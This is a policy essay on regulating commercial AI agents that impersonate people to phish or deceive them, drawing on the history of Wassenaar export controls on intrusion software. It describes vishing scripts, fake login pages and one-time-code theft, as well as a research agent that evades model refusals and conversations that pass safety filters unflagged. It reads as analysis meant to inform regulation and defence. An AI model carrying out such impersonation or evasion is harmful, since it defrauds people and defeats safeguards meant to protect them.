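# Regulating commercial AI agents that impersonate and deceive: lessons from the control of hacking tools

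## What deceptive agent services are, and how states control dual-use tools

A deceptive agent service is a commercial service in which an AI system converses with people under a false identity or pretext, with little or no human direction. The system may phone them, text them or write to them on social media. The customer wants to get money, a password or other information from them, or only to find out whether they would give it away. Such services are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to control another dual-use product sold by private firms, software for breaking into computers, and that experience is the nearest guide to what might work for deceptive agent services.

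Suppose a bank's security department hires a firm to test employees with a deceptive phone call. An AI system calls an employee, claims to be from the IT desk, and says the bank is moving all staff to passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device in place of a password. It says the employee must enrol today and reads out the address of a web page. If the employee types in a password there, the mistake goes into a report, and the employee may be given an hour of training. Brightside, which sells such tests, advertises an AI caller that adapts in real time to the employee's answers. The client's administrator chooses the goal of the attack beforehand and can pair the call with a deceptive email.

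A thief can make the same call, word for word. *Welcome to BlackFile*, by Google's investigators Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026), described the method of an extortion group that had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK since early 2026. The caller often rings the employee's personal mobile, which the company's security tools don't cover, poses as the help desk and cites a compulsory move to passkeys. As the employee types a name and password into a copy of the company's login page, the thieves enter both on the real one. When the real page requires a second proof of identity, the employee supplies the code, thinking it is part of the set-up, and the thieves then register a device of their own so that they can come back. In one case they then downloaded more than a million files. These callers were mostly people the group had hired, but software can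 now do their job. *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (Abnormal AI, 2026) describes ATHR, a criminal platform that supplies an AI caller.

Both calls are social engineering, which means getting access, money or information by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects several definitions. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password. The one in the agency's digital-identity guidelines also covers unauthorised access and fraud, so it fits the telephone thief better. In security, pretexting means inventing an identity or scenario to deceive someone, and IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* gives posing as an IT support technician as an example. Lawyers use "pretexting" more narrowly, for obtaining information by pretending to be someone entitled to it. Vishing is phishing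 by voice call, and NIST's *phishing* defines phishing as attempting to acquire sensitive data while posing as a legitimate business or reputable person.

A penetration test is an attack on an organisation's defences that a tester makes with the organisation's permission, to find weaknesses. TechTarget's *social engineering penetration testing* explains that some of these tests consist of trying typical scams on the staff. The permission, called authorisation, comes from whoever is legally entitled to allow the test. It sets the scope: which employees the tester may call, on which numbers, under what pretexts, and what must happen to any password the tester obtains. A test call made for a bank sounds the same as a thief's call, but the two differ in authorisation and in how the caller uses the password.

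### Who buys them

Four groups have a use for these products: organisations that test themselves, criminals, police and intelligence bodies, and researchers.

The organisations have some reason to worry. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reported a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of chief information security officers had encountered AI deepfake attacks in the past year. A deepfake is a synthetic imitation of a real person's voice or image. The figure is a poor measure of how many callers were autonomous agents, because a human fraudster can also speak through a cloned voice.

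Sources disagree about how widely criminals use AI callers. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) linked a reported rise in voice phishing to voice cloning and warned that AI makes such attacks easier to scale, but it described no particular case. Six weeks later the security journalist Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, wrote that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. In the article's main example, a hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, using a phone call to a customer-support agent and a fake login page. Google's account of hired callers supports Whittaker's claim, and both accounts draw on actual break-ins, so they carry more weight than the bank's general warning. The leading groups evidently succeed with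 human callers. AI callers may matter more to criminals who have no trained callers, and Whittaker acknowledges that AI could make it easier for newcomers to start.

Police officers have long worked under false identities, and vendors now offer to automate the work. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* found that police departments near the US–Mexico border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. The article drew on contracts and internal documents obtained through public records requests. Overwatch supplies AI personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and political activists. By the summer of 2024, the product had led to no known arrests. Even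 so, KASU's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) describes a company offering AI personas to departments across the country.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) quotes a wish list of technology that the US Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years, including AI agents to increase the scale of its influence operations abroad. The software would read online discussions and reply to posts. It would also look into the profiles of people who try to discredit the command's messages and use what it finds to write something that might influence them individually. A spokesman answered that the command's rules require human oversight of all such systems and that its operations do not target the American public. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, defended the purchase as a necessary response to Chinese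 and Russian campaigns. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied that offensive and defensive uses are the same, and that a state which acquires the technology for defence can use it precisely as its adversaries do. Her point also applies to the bank's test, and it is why a buyer's declared purpose can never settle the matter alone.

Researchers build deceptive agents more often than they buy them. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI phone agent called ViKing from publicly accessible components and tested it on 240 people recruited through an online panel. Of these, 52% gave away sensitive information, and about 68% found the caller credible and trustworthy. People who sign up for an experiment may be more or less guarded than a bank's help desk, so the 52% does not predict the success rate against real targets.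 The cost of a successful attack, between $0.38 and $1.13, is more informative. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a related system, Badhe's ScamAgent, which remembers the conversation, splits a malicious goal into smaller steps and gets past the refusals that developers train into language models. The same paper notes that such research has mostly measured success, evasion and cost, and has done little to study how the people called judge the voice.

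### Where the law can act

A government that wants to stop a thief's call without stopping a bank's can intervene at several points, from the development of the software to the call itself. It can define the item and restrict it, whoever holds it. It can leave possession alone and regulate all sales, or only sales abroad. It can require sellers to hold a licence or vet customers (check who a buyer is and what the buyer will do with the product), or make sellers liable for harm their customers cause. In the US, the doctrine of means and instrumentalities can make a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers. A government might also allow only qualified testers to buy, or exclude named groups. It can punish the act of deception regardless of the tool used. Finally, it can require disclosure, so that people learn they are talking to a machine.

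Controls at the earlier points act before the harm, but they also burden people who intend none. ViKing shows why it is hard to control the item itself. It combined a language model, speech synthesis and a telephone connection, all of which have many innocent uses, so a rule would have to cover the combination or the purpose. Rules that name buyers are hard to apply when groups change their names. The BlackFile group announced in May 2026 that it was shutting down "under this name". By August, Google had found that the same people, or close associates, were operating as Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon (Mitchell, 2026, *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift*).

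Punishing the deception itself does not affect honest testers, provided that the law recognises their authorisation, but enforcement requires finding the deceiver. Dutch police had a recording of the Odido caller's voice, yet in September 2026 they still had to publish a reconstruction of the call and ask the public to identify the speaker. Thieves will ignore a duty to disclose, and testers who comply with it may spoil their tests.

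### How an export control works

States first tried to restrain the trade in hacking tools in 2013, using export control, which requires exporters to get a government licence before sending a listed item abroad or to certain users. Hinck (2018) points out in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that export control is not a ban.

Suppose that a US company wants to sell its AI caller to a foreign bank, as software for the bank to run. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, sets out what the company must work through:

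1. The company establishes whether the Export Administration Regulations apply to the product at all.
2. It looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, which sorts items by their characteristics and use and gives each entry a classification number. Software that fits no entry gets the residual label EAR99.
3. It checks the general prohibitions, which rule out certain users and uses unless the government agrees. An EAR99 item that meets no prohibition needs no licence.
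4. For a listed item, it consults a chart of countries. An X in the box for the bank's country means that a licence requirement applies there.
5. It checks the customer against a government screening list. It may not proceed if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.
6. It sees whether a licence exception is available. BIS's *About Licensing* defines this as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise require a licence.
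7. If none is, it applies for the licence.

The wording of the list therefore determines which products need a licence. If an entry is too narrow, the product it was meant to cover leaves as EAR99; if it is too wide, ordinary security software needs a licence too. Export controls suit dual-use products because they check the country, customer and use. An exporter might be free to sell an AI caller to a bank in one country but need a licence to sell it to a security service in another, or be barred from that sale altogether. Lawmakers can also write a research exemption, which leaves defined security research or information sharing outside a prohibition or licence duty. All of these rules depend on exporters following the required steps. A testing firm that advertises under its own name could lose business if it skips them, while people who sell to thieves have much less to lose.

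States coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War export-control regime. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and most of Europe, but not China. The munitions list has 22 main entries, including tanks and ammunition. An entry on deceptive software would presumably go on the dual-use list, which includes computers, telecommunications and information security. All decisions require consensus, so any member can block a new entry.

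An entry that all 42 members have accepted binds exporters only once their own state enacts it. The World Trade Organization, or WTO, describes Wassenaar decisions as "politically binding". A government that fails to act on one lets its partners down, but a company in that country breaks no law by selling the item. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, last amended in December 2025, carry a warning that entries may take effect on different dates in different states. Members report certain sales and refusals to one another, but each decides alone whether to permit a transfer, so a bank or a security service that one member turns away may find a supplier in another.

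States adopted Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software unevenly. The entry covers, roughly, software that evades or defeats a device's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. The European Union had it on its own list from 2015, while the United States proposed a rule and then withdrew it. Hinck notes that Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but has a law that adopts its controls automatically.

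### A target who is a person

The legal basis for penetration testing of computers is simple. A computer's owner can authorise an attack on it, and the computer has no interests of its own that would require telling it. Permission therefore distinguishes a tester from a criminal intruder, even when both use the same software.

A deceptive agent targets a person. A bank can authorise a test of its own procedures, and the passwords at stake open its own systems, but it does not own the employee who answers the phone. Asking the employee to agree to the particular call in advance would ruin the test. CloneX's *Cyberattack Simulations* offers to clone the voice of someone trusted, such as a manager, "with permission", and to ring an employee who does not know that the call is a test. That permission covers the use of the voice, but the employee has not consented to the call. The employee may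 be speaking on a private phone, as the BlackFile group's victims often were, and may mention an illness or a debt that the employer has no right to know about. When police use personas such as Overwatch's, there is no organisation that could authorise the deception on behalf of the suspect or protester.

Governments designed export lists and research exemptions for hacking tools around machines whose owners could consent. Deceptive agent services act on people, which raises the question of how much of that law can carry over and what would have to replace the owner's consent.

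## Who sells deceptive agents: security-testing firms and the criminal platform ATHR

A law restricting the sale of deceptive agents has to cover the ones criminals sell without also covering the ones security-testing firms sell. This is hard because the two products are now much the same.

### ATHR

ATHR is a criminal platform for fraud in which the victim makes the phone call. It costs $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. According to Abnormal AI, the email-security company that reported on ATHR in April 2026, the buyer sends emails that imitate a security alert from a well-known company and contain a telephone number. When a recipient calls the number, ATHR connects them to an AI agent or a human operator. The AI agent follows a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the person's account and tries to obtain a six-digit verification code. The victim may also type a name and password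 into a copy of the company's login page, where the operator can read them during the call. ATHR includes copies for eight brands, among them Google, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Criminals had all these parts before, but they had to obtain each one separately, make them work together, and find people to make the calls. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* points out that earlier platforms of this type relied on people to talk to the victims. With ATHR, one person using a browser can run campaigns that impersonate several companies at once.

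The price is low compared with what a theft can bring in. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts the year's internet crime complaints from the public, lists about 4,700 complaints of account takeover with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 each. A buyer who keeps 90% of the takings recovers the $4,000 fee after stealing about $4,450, so one theft of average size would repay it 17 times over. A few very large thefts probably raise the average, and people who lose little are less likely to complain, but a theft a tenth as large would still cover the fee.

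The commission also matters legally, because sellers who take a tenth of the profits from every theft can hardly claim that they sold a neutral tool and did not know how it would be used.

Abnormal's evidence is mostly screenshots of the platform, and the company sells protection against the emails that ATHR sends. One screenshot showed a dashboard with 243 interactions in total and 12 sessions in progress. If the dashboard was genuine and not a sales demonstration, ATHR had active users. The numbers don't show how many victims lost money, or how many spoke to the AI agent rather than a human operator.

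### The testing firms

Adaptive Security competes with Brightside's adaptive AI caller and CloneX's imitations of a manager's voice. It sells simulated voice-phishing campaigns that can reach tens of thousands of calls a day. The client learns how many employees answered, how many called back and how long the calls lasted, and an AI system summarizes each call. Employees who answer or call back then receive an email saying the call was a simulation.

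Adaptive also tests shared phone numbers, such as those of help desks and call centres. Its AI agent works through the recorded menu until it reaches an employee, then begins the deception. Adaptive says it tests these lines because a single successful call can do outsized damage. The theft from Odido, which began with a call to a customer-support agent, supports this claim.

Customer vetting matters more for shared numbers, though. If a client supplies the direct numbers of 500 people, the list is some evidence that those people work for the client. But a help-desk number is often public, so a dishonest customer could enter a competitor's, and the AI agent would navigate that company's phone menu just as well. The vendor therefore has to confirm before the first call that the client has authority over the line.

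Threatcop combines email, WhatsApp and an AI call in one exercise. The employee first gets an email that appears to come from a familiar brand, such as a bank or a courier. Clicking on it opens a WhatsApp conversation with what looks like one of the brand's support agents. Threatcop adapts the call to the employee's job, so someone in finance hears about suspicious activity on a business account, while someone in IT support hears about a system access problem. Threatcop says it chose WhatsApp because people use it every day and are less guarded there than on an unfamiliar web form. The test therefore reaches employees in an app that many of them also use to talk to family and friends.

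### Where the products differ

The table compares ATHR with these commercial tests and gives the source of each difference.

| Feature | ATHR | Commercial tests | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Email with a telephone number | Email, chat message or call | Little difference |
| False identity | Support staff of a well-known company | Support staff of a well-known company, the IT desk or a manager | Permission, where the vendor has it |
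| Conversation | AI agent or human operator | AI agent | Little difference |
| Information for the customer | Working passwords, call recordings and transcripts | Adaptive Security lists response rates, call lengths and summaries | Software, although a vendor could change it |
| After the call | The customer can enter the victim's account | The employee learns that it was a test | Software and the customer's conduct |
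| Payment | $4,000 and a share of the profits | A fee from the organisation under test | Contract |
| Choice of targets | Anyone | The client's own staff | Authorisation and customer vetting |

ATHR's buyers pose as Google support staff without Google's consent, and security testers sometimes impersonate companies without consent too. A bank can authorise a test of its own employees, for example, but it cannot give the tester permission to use a courier's name. A ban on software that impersonates companies without their consent would therefore prohibit some honest tests.

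ATHR's software differs most clearly from a testing firm's in how it handles passwords. ATHR's buyer needs the actual password, and the verification code before it expires. A tester who only wants to know whether an employee would give a password away can record that the employee typed something and discard what was typed. Lawmakers could require this of every testing product, and an inspector could check it without asking about anyone's intentions.

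Such a rule would interfere with penetration tests in which the client also wants to know how far an intruder could get with a stolen password, because the tester has to keep the password long enough to try it. When an employee reads out a code on a voice call, the code also remains in any recording or transcript. A rule for AI callers would therefore have to cover recordings and transcripts, along with anything private that the employee mentions.

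If a security-testing vendor let its customers enter any phone number, showed them the captured passwords and dropped the email that reveals the test, it would be selling a thief most of what ATHR provides. The remaining differences, authorisation and customer vetting, lie outside the software. They keep the product lawful, and both depend on the vendor's diligence. The companies that supply the language models and synthetic voices could also vet their customers, though they are less directly involved in the calls.

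### How people respond to AI callers

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 4,100 US adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. Leading voice models generated some of the calls, and human callers made others for comparison. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants complied. Compliance was highest when a relative seemed to be in distress, with up to 36% saying they would or might do what the caller asked. The caller's persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of compliance, and participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones.

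These people were judging a scenario and had no money at stake. On a real call, someone who hears a grandchild's voice may panic, while someone at work may be too busy to listen. The higher rate in the ViKing experiment, 52%, came from live calls, so the difference does not show that AI callers have become worse.

A criminal does not need a high success rate. If one call in a hundred succeeded, 10,000 calls would still yield 100 victims, and a machine can make that many cheaply. Heiding and colleagues similarly conclude that the main risk comes from the economics of automation rather than superhuman persuasion, although they don't rule out such persuasion in future systems.

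People also have trouble recognising an AI voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 participants classified 16 audio samples as human or synthetic. They did little better than chance, yet reported moderate to high confidence. The sample is small, but the result casts doubt on any defence that relies on employees or customers noticing that a caller is a machine.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a longer deception, in which the victim has days to become suspicious. It concerns romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build an emotional relationship by text message and then steer the victim into a fake investment. The researchers told participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent. Both partners followed an agenda based on the playbooks of real scammers, and on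 the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI agent, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

The gap is large but uncertain. Only 22 people completed the week, so 46% and 18% are roughly ten people and four. The human partners had six hours of training and did the work as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas scammers practise for months. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI agent recommended a productivity app, which some participants may have preferred. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger. The experiment does show that an AI agent can keep up a false identity for a week with people who believe they are talking to a human.

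Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which scan text for harmful content. The filters flagged none of them, probably because each message is friendly when read alone and only the purpose of the whole conversation is harmful. A model company that inspects messages one by one would miss a customer running this kind of scam.

Some researchers use language models in place of human victims. *From Trust to Compromise* (2026) requires the simulated victim to complete a step outside the conversation, such as submitting a password on a malicious site. This is a better measure of deception than a model's statement that it was convinced. The study used these conversations to test PhishGate, a program that scores the risk of a chat in real time. PhishGate detected more of the attacks than an earlier real-time method, but the paper calls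 such defences both promising and brittle. Simulated victims let researchers compare defences without deceiving anyone, but they cannot show how often people would be deceived, because a language model has no savings to lose or relatives to worry about.

### How far criminals have automated the work

*There's a $4,000 Vishing Platform You Need to Know About* (2026), by the security vendor Doppel, describes ATHR as a "fully autonomous, AI-driven call center". Abnormal's more detailed account supports that description only for the call itself, and only when the buyer chooses the AI agent. A person still selects the brand, sends the emails and watches the sessions. That person can move a victim to a different page mid-call, or rewrite the email if too few people call. ATHR also has a workspace for human operators who take calls themselves with help from an AI assistant, which suggests that the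 AI agent cannot handle every call.

In the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, people do even more of the work. Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated some of the compounds' software at Black Hat USA, a security conference, in August 2026. He emphasised that the software assists a human scammer and does not run the fraud itself (Witts, 2026, *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*). Some programs translate messages or suggest replies that suit the victim and the worker's false persona. Another tracks the progress of each fraud and sets a daily target for contacts, and managers punish workers who miss it. Many of the workers are victims of trafficking.

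Interviews with the workers support the same conclusion. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues spoke to 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom were trafficking survivors. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, improve the tone of a message or draft a reply. Far fewer described trials of automation, such as a single worker using AI to hold several conversations at once. There were reports of software that made the first contact with victims, but none of software that ran the whole fraud or even the whole trust-building stage.

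Software could take over much of the work. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built trust with them, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff then extracted the money, a stage the insiders thought too important to leave to a machine. They said the main obstacle to automating the rest was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a model company for each conversation.

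That seems to conflict with the cost analysis by Heiding and colleagues, who found that voice phishing by human callers loses money at US wages, while several AI models make it profitable. Both can be right, because the compounds don't pay US wages. Automation appeals first to criminals without a captive workforce, who are ATHR's natural customers. The type of fraud also matters. ATHR's AI agent needs only one code from a short call, so frequent failures matter little, whereas a compound may spend weeks on a victim and one clumsy reply would waste all that work.

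Interpol estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods (cited in Seals, 2026, *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana*). The estimate covers AI-enhanced fraud in general, so it does not show that autonomous callers earn more than workers assisted by AI.

The balance may not last. Gressel and colleagues expect the compounds to automate more as models become cheaper and as police raids make a large workforce harder to keep. If they are right, success against the compounds would increase demand for deceptive agents. Huber's talk came more than six months after their paper, and a person still operated the tools he showed.

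### Losses and the $129 million case

The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. About $6.9 billion of that came from four types of fraud in which the criminal usually poses as someone else: business email compromise, where a fraudster typically imitates an executive or a supplier to divert a payment; fake technical support; romance fraud; and impersonation of government officials. Deception under a false identity was thus a very large business, whether or not AI was involved.

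For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that referred to AI. It received 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and that the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low.

These figures probably greatly understate how often criminals use AI, because a complaint is counted only if it mentions AI, and victims often cannot tell whether it was used. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. If the 34 insiders who used ChatGPT every day were typical of those groups, AI played some part in far more than $632 million of losses. But the $893 million figure may overstate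 losses from deceptive agents, since it includes fraud in which a person only used AI to improve a message or make a false picture. No published total isolates the losses from AI systems that conduct the conversation themselves.

The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, as is the federation's estimate of $148.2 billion for all online crime. The federation appears to have scaled up both FBI figures by the same factor to allow for victims who never complain. This adjustment does not account for victims who complain without realising that AI was involved.

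The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges by New York prosecutors against three men over the theft of $129 million from companies around the world. The men allegedly used AI to imitate the voices or images of chief executives and of lawyers at major firms, and persuaded employees to wire money. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that they targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) adds that the callers often approached accounting departments, whose staff can make payments.

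These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three men are pending. If the allegations are true, this one scheme took about half as much as the roughly $261 million in AI-related losses outside investment fraud that the FBI recorded for 2025. The comparison is rough, because the scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and some victims were abroad, but it is another reason to think the official count misses a good deal.

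The case provides less evidence about autonomy. "Super intelligence" is the department's own term for the technology, and Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the announcement does not name the tools. A person speaking through a cloned voice could have made every call. Whether one did makes little difference to the prosecution. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, and prosecutors could bring them against someone who had imitated the voices without AI.

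## The 2013 control on intrusion software and the US rule withdrawn in 2015

The first international control on hacking tools grew out of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Activists and journalists found that European companies had sold surveillance technology to governments that used it against their critics. The French company Amesys had supplied Gaddafi's Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. Customers of FinFisher, a brand of spyware for police and intelligence agencies, had allegedly targeted 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). Privacy International, a British charity, had campaigned for controls on such exports.

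France asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale, and Britain asked for controls on tools for breaking into individual devices. Human rights are not a formal reason for adding an item to Wassenaar's lists, but Privacy International thought human rights concerns partly motivated both governments. The members accepted both proposals in December 2013.

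The French entry caused little dispute. It applies only to a product that performs every function on a long list, and US officials expected it to catch five or six systems. The British entry, on intrusion software, led to years of argument, although its intended targets were also few. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress three examples of these targets in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016): the products of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France.

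### The definition

Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software, and each condition offers two alternatives.

1. Someone has "specially designed or modified" the software either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat the protective countermeasures of a computer or other network-capable device.
2. The software either extracts or modifies data, or changes the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program will carry out "externally provided instructions".

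Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the machine. Network-capable devices include phones and smart meters. A program's standard execution path is the sequence of steps its author intended. An attacker who finds a suitable flaw can make the program run the attacker's instructions instead.

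The phrase "specially designed" narrows the first condition. Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* explains that an item qualifies only if its development gave it the properties that make it meet the description. A program that could incidentally evade a firewall would probably not meet the condition.

The definition also excludes hypervisors (which run virtual machines), debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, software that protects copyright, and software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs to track or recover a device. Only the exclusion for tracking software depends on who installs the product. Nothing else in the definition refers to the device owner's permission, so it can cover both a penetration tester's software and a thief's.

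ATHR's AI caller does not meet the definition, because a thief who gets a password by deceiving its owner does not need to defeat the device's protections. FinFisher's FinFly Web combined deception with intrusion. It let customers build fake websites offering bogus software updates, which tricked people into installing FinFisher's spyware. Anderson concludes that the 2013 control covers FinFly Web because it delivers intrusion software. The control would not have applied if the fake page had only collected a password.

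### What the list covered

The most important choice in the drafting was to leave intrusion software itself off the list. The main entries instead cover the things around it:

- **4.A.5:** systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- **4.D.4:** software specially designed or modified for the same purposes.
- **4.E.1.c:** technology for developing intrusion software. "Technology" here means technical data, such as design plans, and technical assistance, such as training.

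For example, FinSpy, the FinFisher spyware that runs on a target's phone, is intrusion software and needs no licence. The program a police officer uses to create and control copies of FinSpy comes under 4.D.4. A device that an internet provider installs to insert FinSpy into a customer's downloads comes under 4.A.5.

According to Wolf, the list left out intrusion software because anyone with an infected computer could otherwise have become an exporter without knowing it, for example by forwarding an infected email to someone abroad. British officials told Privacy International that they also wanted researchers to be able to share samples of malicious software.

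An early critique in Just Security questioned whether the separation was technically possible. A program that installs spyware may differ from an ordinary installer only in the line that names the file to install, and it is hard to say when that line makes the installer "specially designed" for intrusion.

The entry on technology weakened the arrangement further, because it applies to the development of intrusion software itself. An exporter could therefore send the software abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to write it. Much of the later dispute concerned this entry.

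Two general notes in the Wassenaar lists narrow the entries on software and technology, but neither applies to 4.A.5, the entry on systems and equipment. The General Technology Note exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The General Software Note exempts public-domain software and software that the public can buy without restriction and install without substantial help. Anderson concludes that the software note exempts Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing tool with public source code. The note also exempts BlackShades, spyware that cost $40 and that state-affiliated attackers have used against dissidents. FinFisher, which cost at least €1,170 for each target device and came with extensive support, remains controlled.

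The software exemption thus depends on how a company sells its product, regardless of the harm the product can do. It also gives vendors an incentive not to screen their customers. Anderson mentions that some vendors of testing tools sell only to security professionals to prevent misuse. Such a vendor does not sell "without restriction", so it could lose an exemption that a less careful competitor keeps. A similar exemption for deceptive agent services would penalise companies that vet their customers.

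### The US proposal of May 2015

The Commerce Department normally turns a Wassenaar decision into US law without asking for comments. But while drafting this rule, its officials began to worry that the technology entry could harm the defence of American networks, so they decided to publish a proposal first. That proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), appeared on 20 May.

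The US rule would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The only licence exceptions would have been a few for governments, such as one for exports to the US government. BIS withheld the exception for mass-market software, which implements part of the General Software Note in US law, because it reasoned that most of the products contained encryption and so could not use that exception anyway. Many of them had relied on a separate exception for encryption products, which they would also have lost. BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licences.

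BIS alarmed the security industry with two statements about the scope of the controls. It said that the entries on systems and software included "network penetration testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities" and that the technology entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

BIS would have looked favourably on applications to export to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to certain commercial partners in favoured countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

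The exception was for products that contained or supported a rootkit or a zero-day exploit. These faced a policy of "presumptive denial", meaning that BIS would normally refuse a licence. A rootkit is software that hides its presence and gives an intruder deep control of a machine. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Each applicant would have had to explain how its product excluded these capabilities, or state that it had them. BIS could also have demanded the relevant source code.

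BIS estimated that filling in an application took 58 minutes. It acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked companies how many more licences they would need.

### A worked example

Suppose a security researcher in Boston finds an undisclosed flaw in a factory control system made by a German company. The researcher writes a proof of concept, a short piece of code showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Factories replace such systems slowly, so the researcher and the company agree to keep the details private.

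BIS addressed cases like this in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), much of which Bratus (2015) quotes in a formal comment on the proposal. Under the FAQ, whether the researcher needed a licence would have depended on what they sent.

| What the researcher sends | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw and its causes | No | The entries do not cover information about a vulnerability |
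| The proof-of-concept code | No | It is at most intrusion software, which is not on the list |
| Private instructions for making an exploit that reliably defeats the system's protections | Yes | This is technology for developing intrusion software |
| The same instructions, on the understanding that they will become public | No | The export rules do not apply to information meant for publication |
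| A commercial toolkit specially designed to generate such exploits | Yes, with refusal likely if it supports zero-day exploits | Entry 4.D.4 covers the toolkit |

The researcher could have sent the private instructions to a Canadian company without a licence, but would have needed one to share them with a foreign student in the researcher's own laboratory. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

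The favourable treatment of commercial partners would not have helped much here, because it applied to foreign companies that had a contract with the US exporter, and a researcher who reports a single flaw usually has no such contract. Wolf told Congress that many people who find flaws are self-taught and unknown to the industry until they report one.

Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that the German company would receive the code without the explanation it most needed, of how the exploit worked. The company would have to work this out itself, and might then issue a fix that blocked the sample exploit but left the underlying flaw open to other attacks. The exemption for publication would not solve this, because many reports of flaws in industrial systems never become public, and publishing the details before factories have installed a fix would help attackers.

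### The objections

Commerce received more than 260 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative.

Bratus focused on the words "generation" and "communication". Security companies study malicious software by running it in a sandbox that exchanges messages with it, so a sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Other defensive tools generate exploits automatically to find out which flaws are dangerous. Bratus argued that defenders need automation because they have to work at the scale of a whole organisation or the internet, and that a control on automation would therefore favour attackers.

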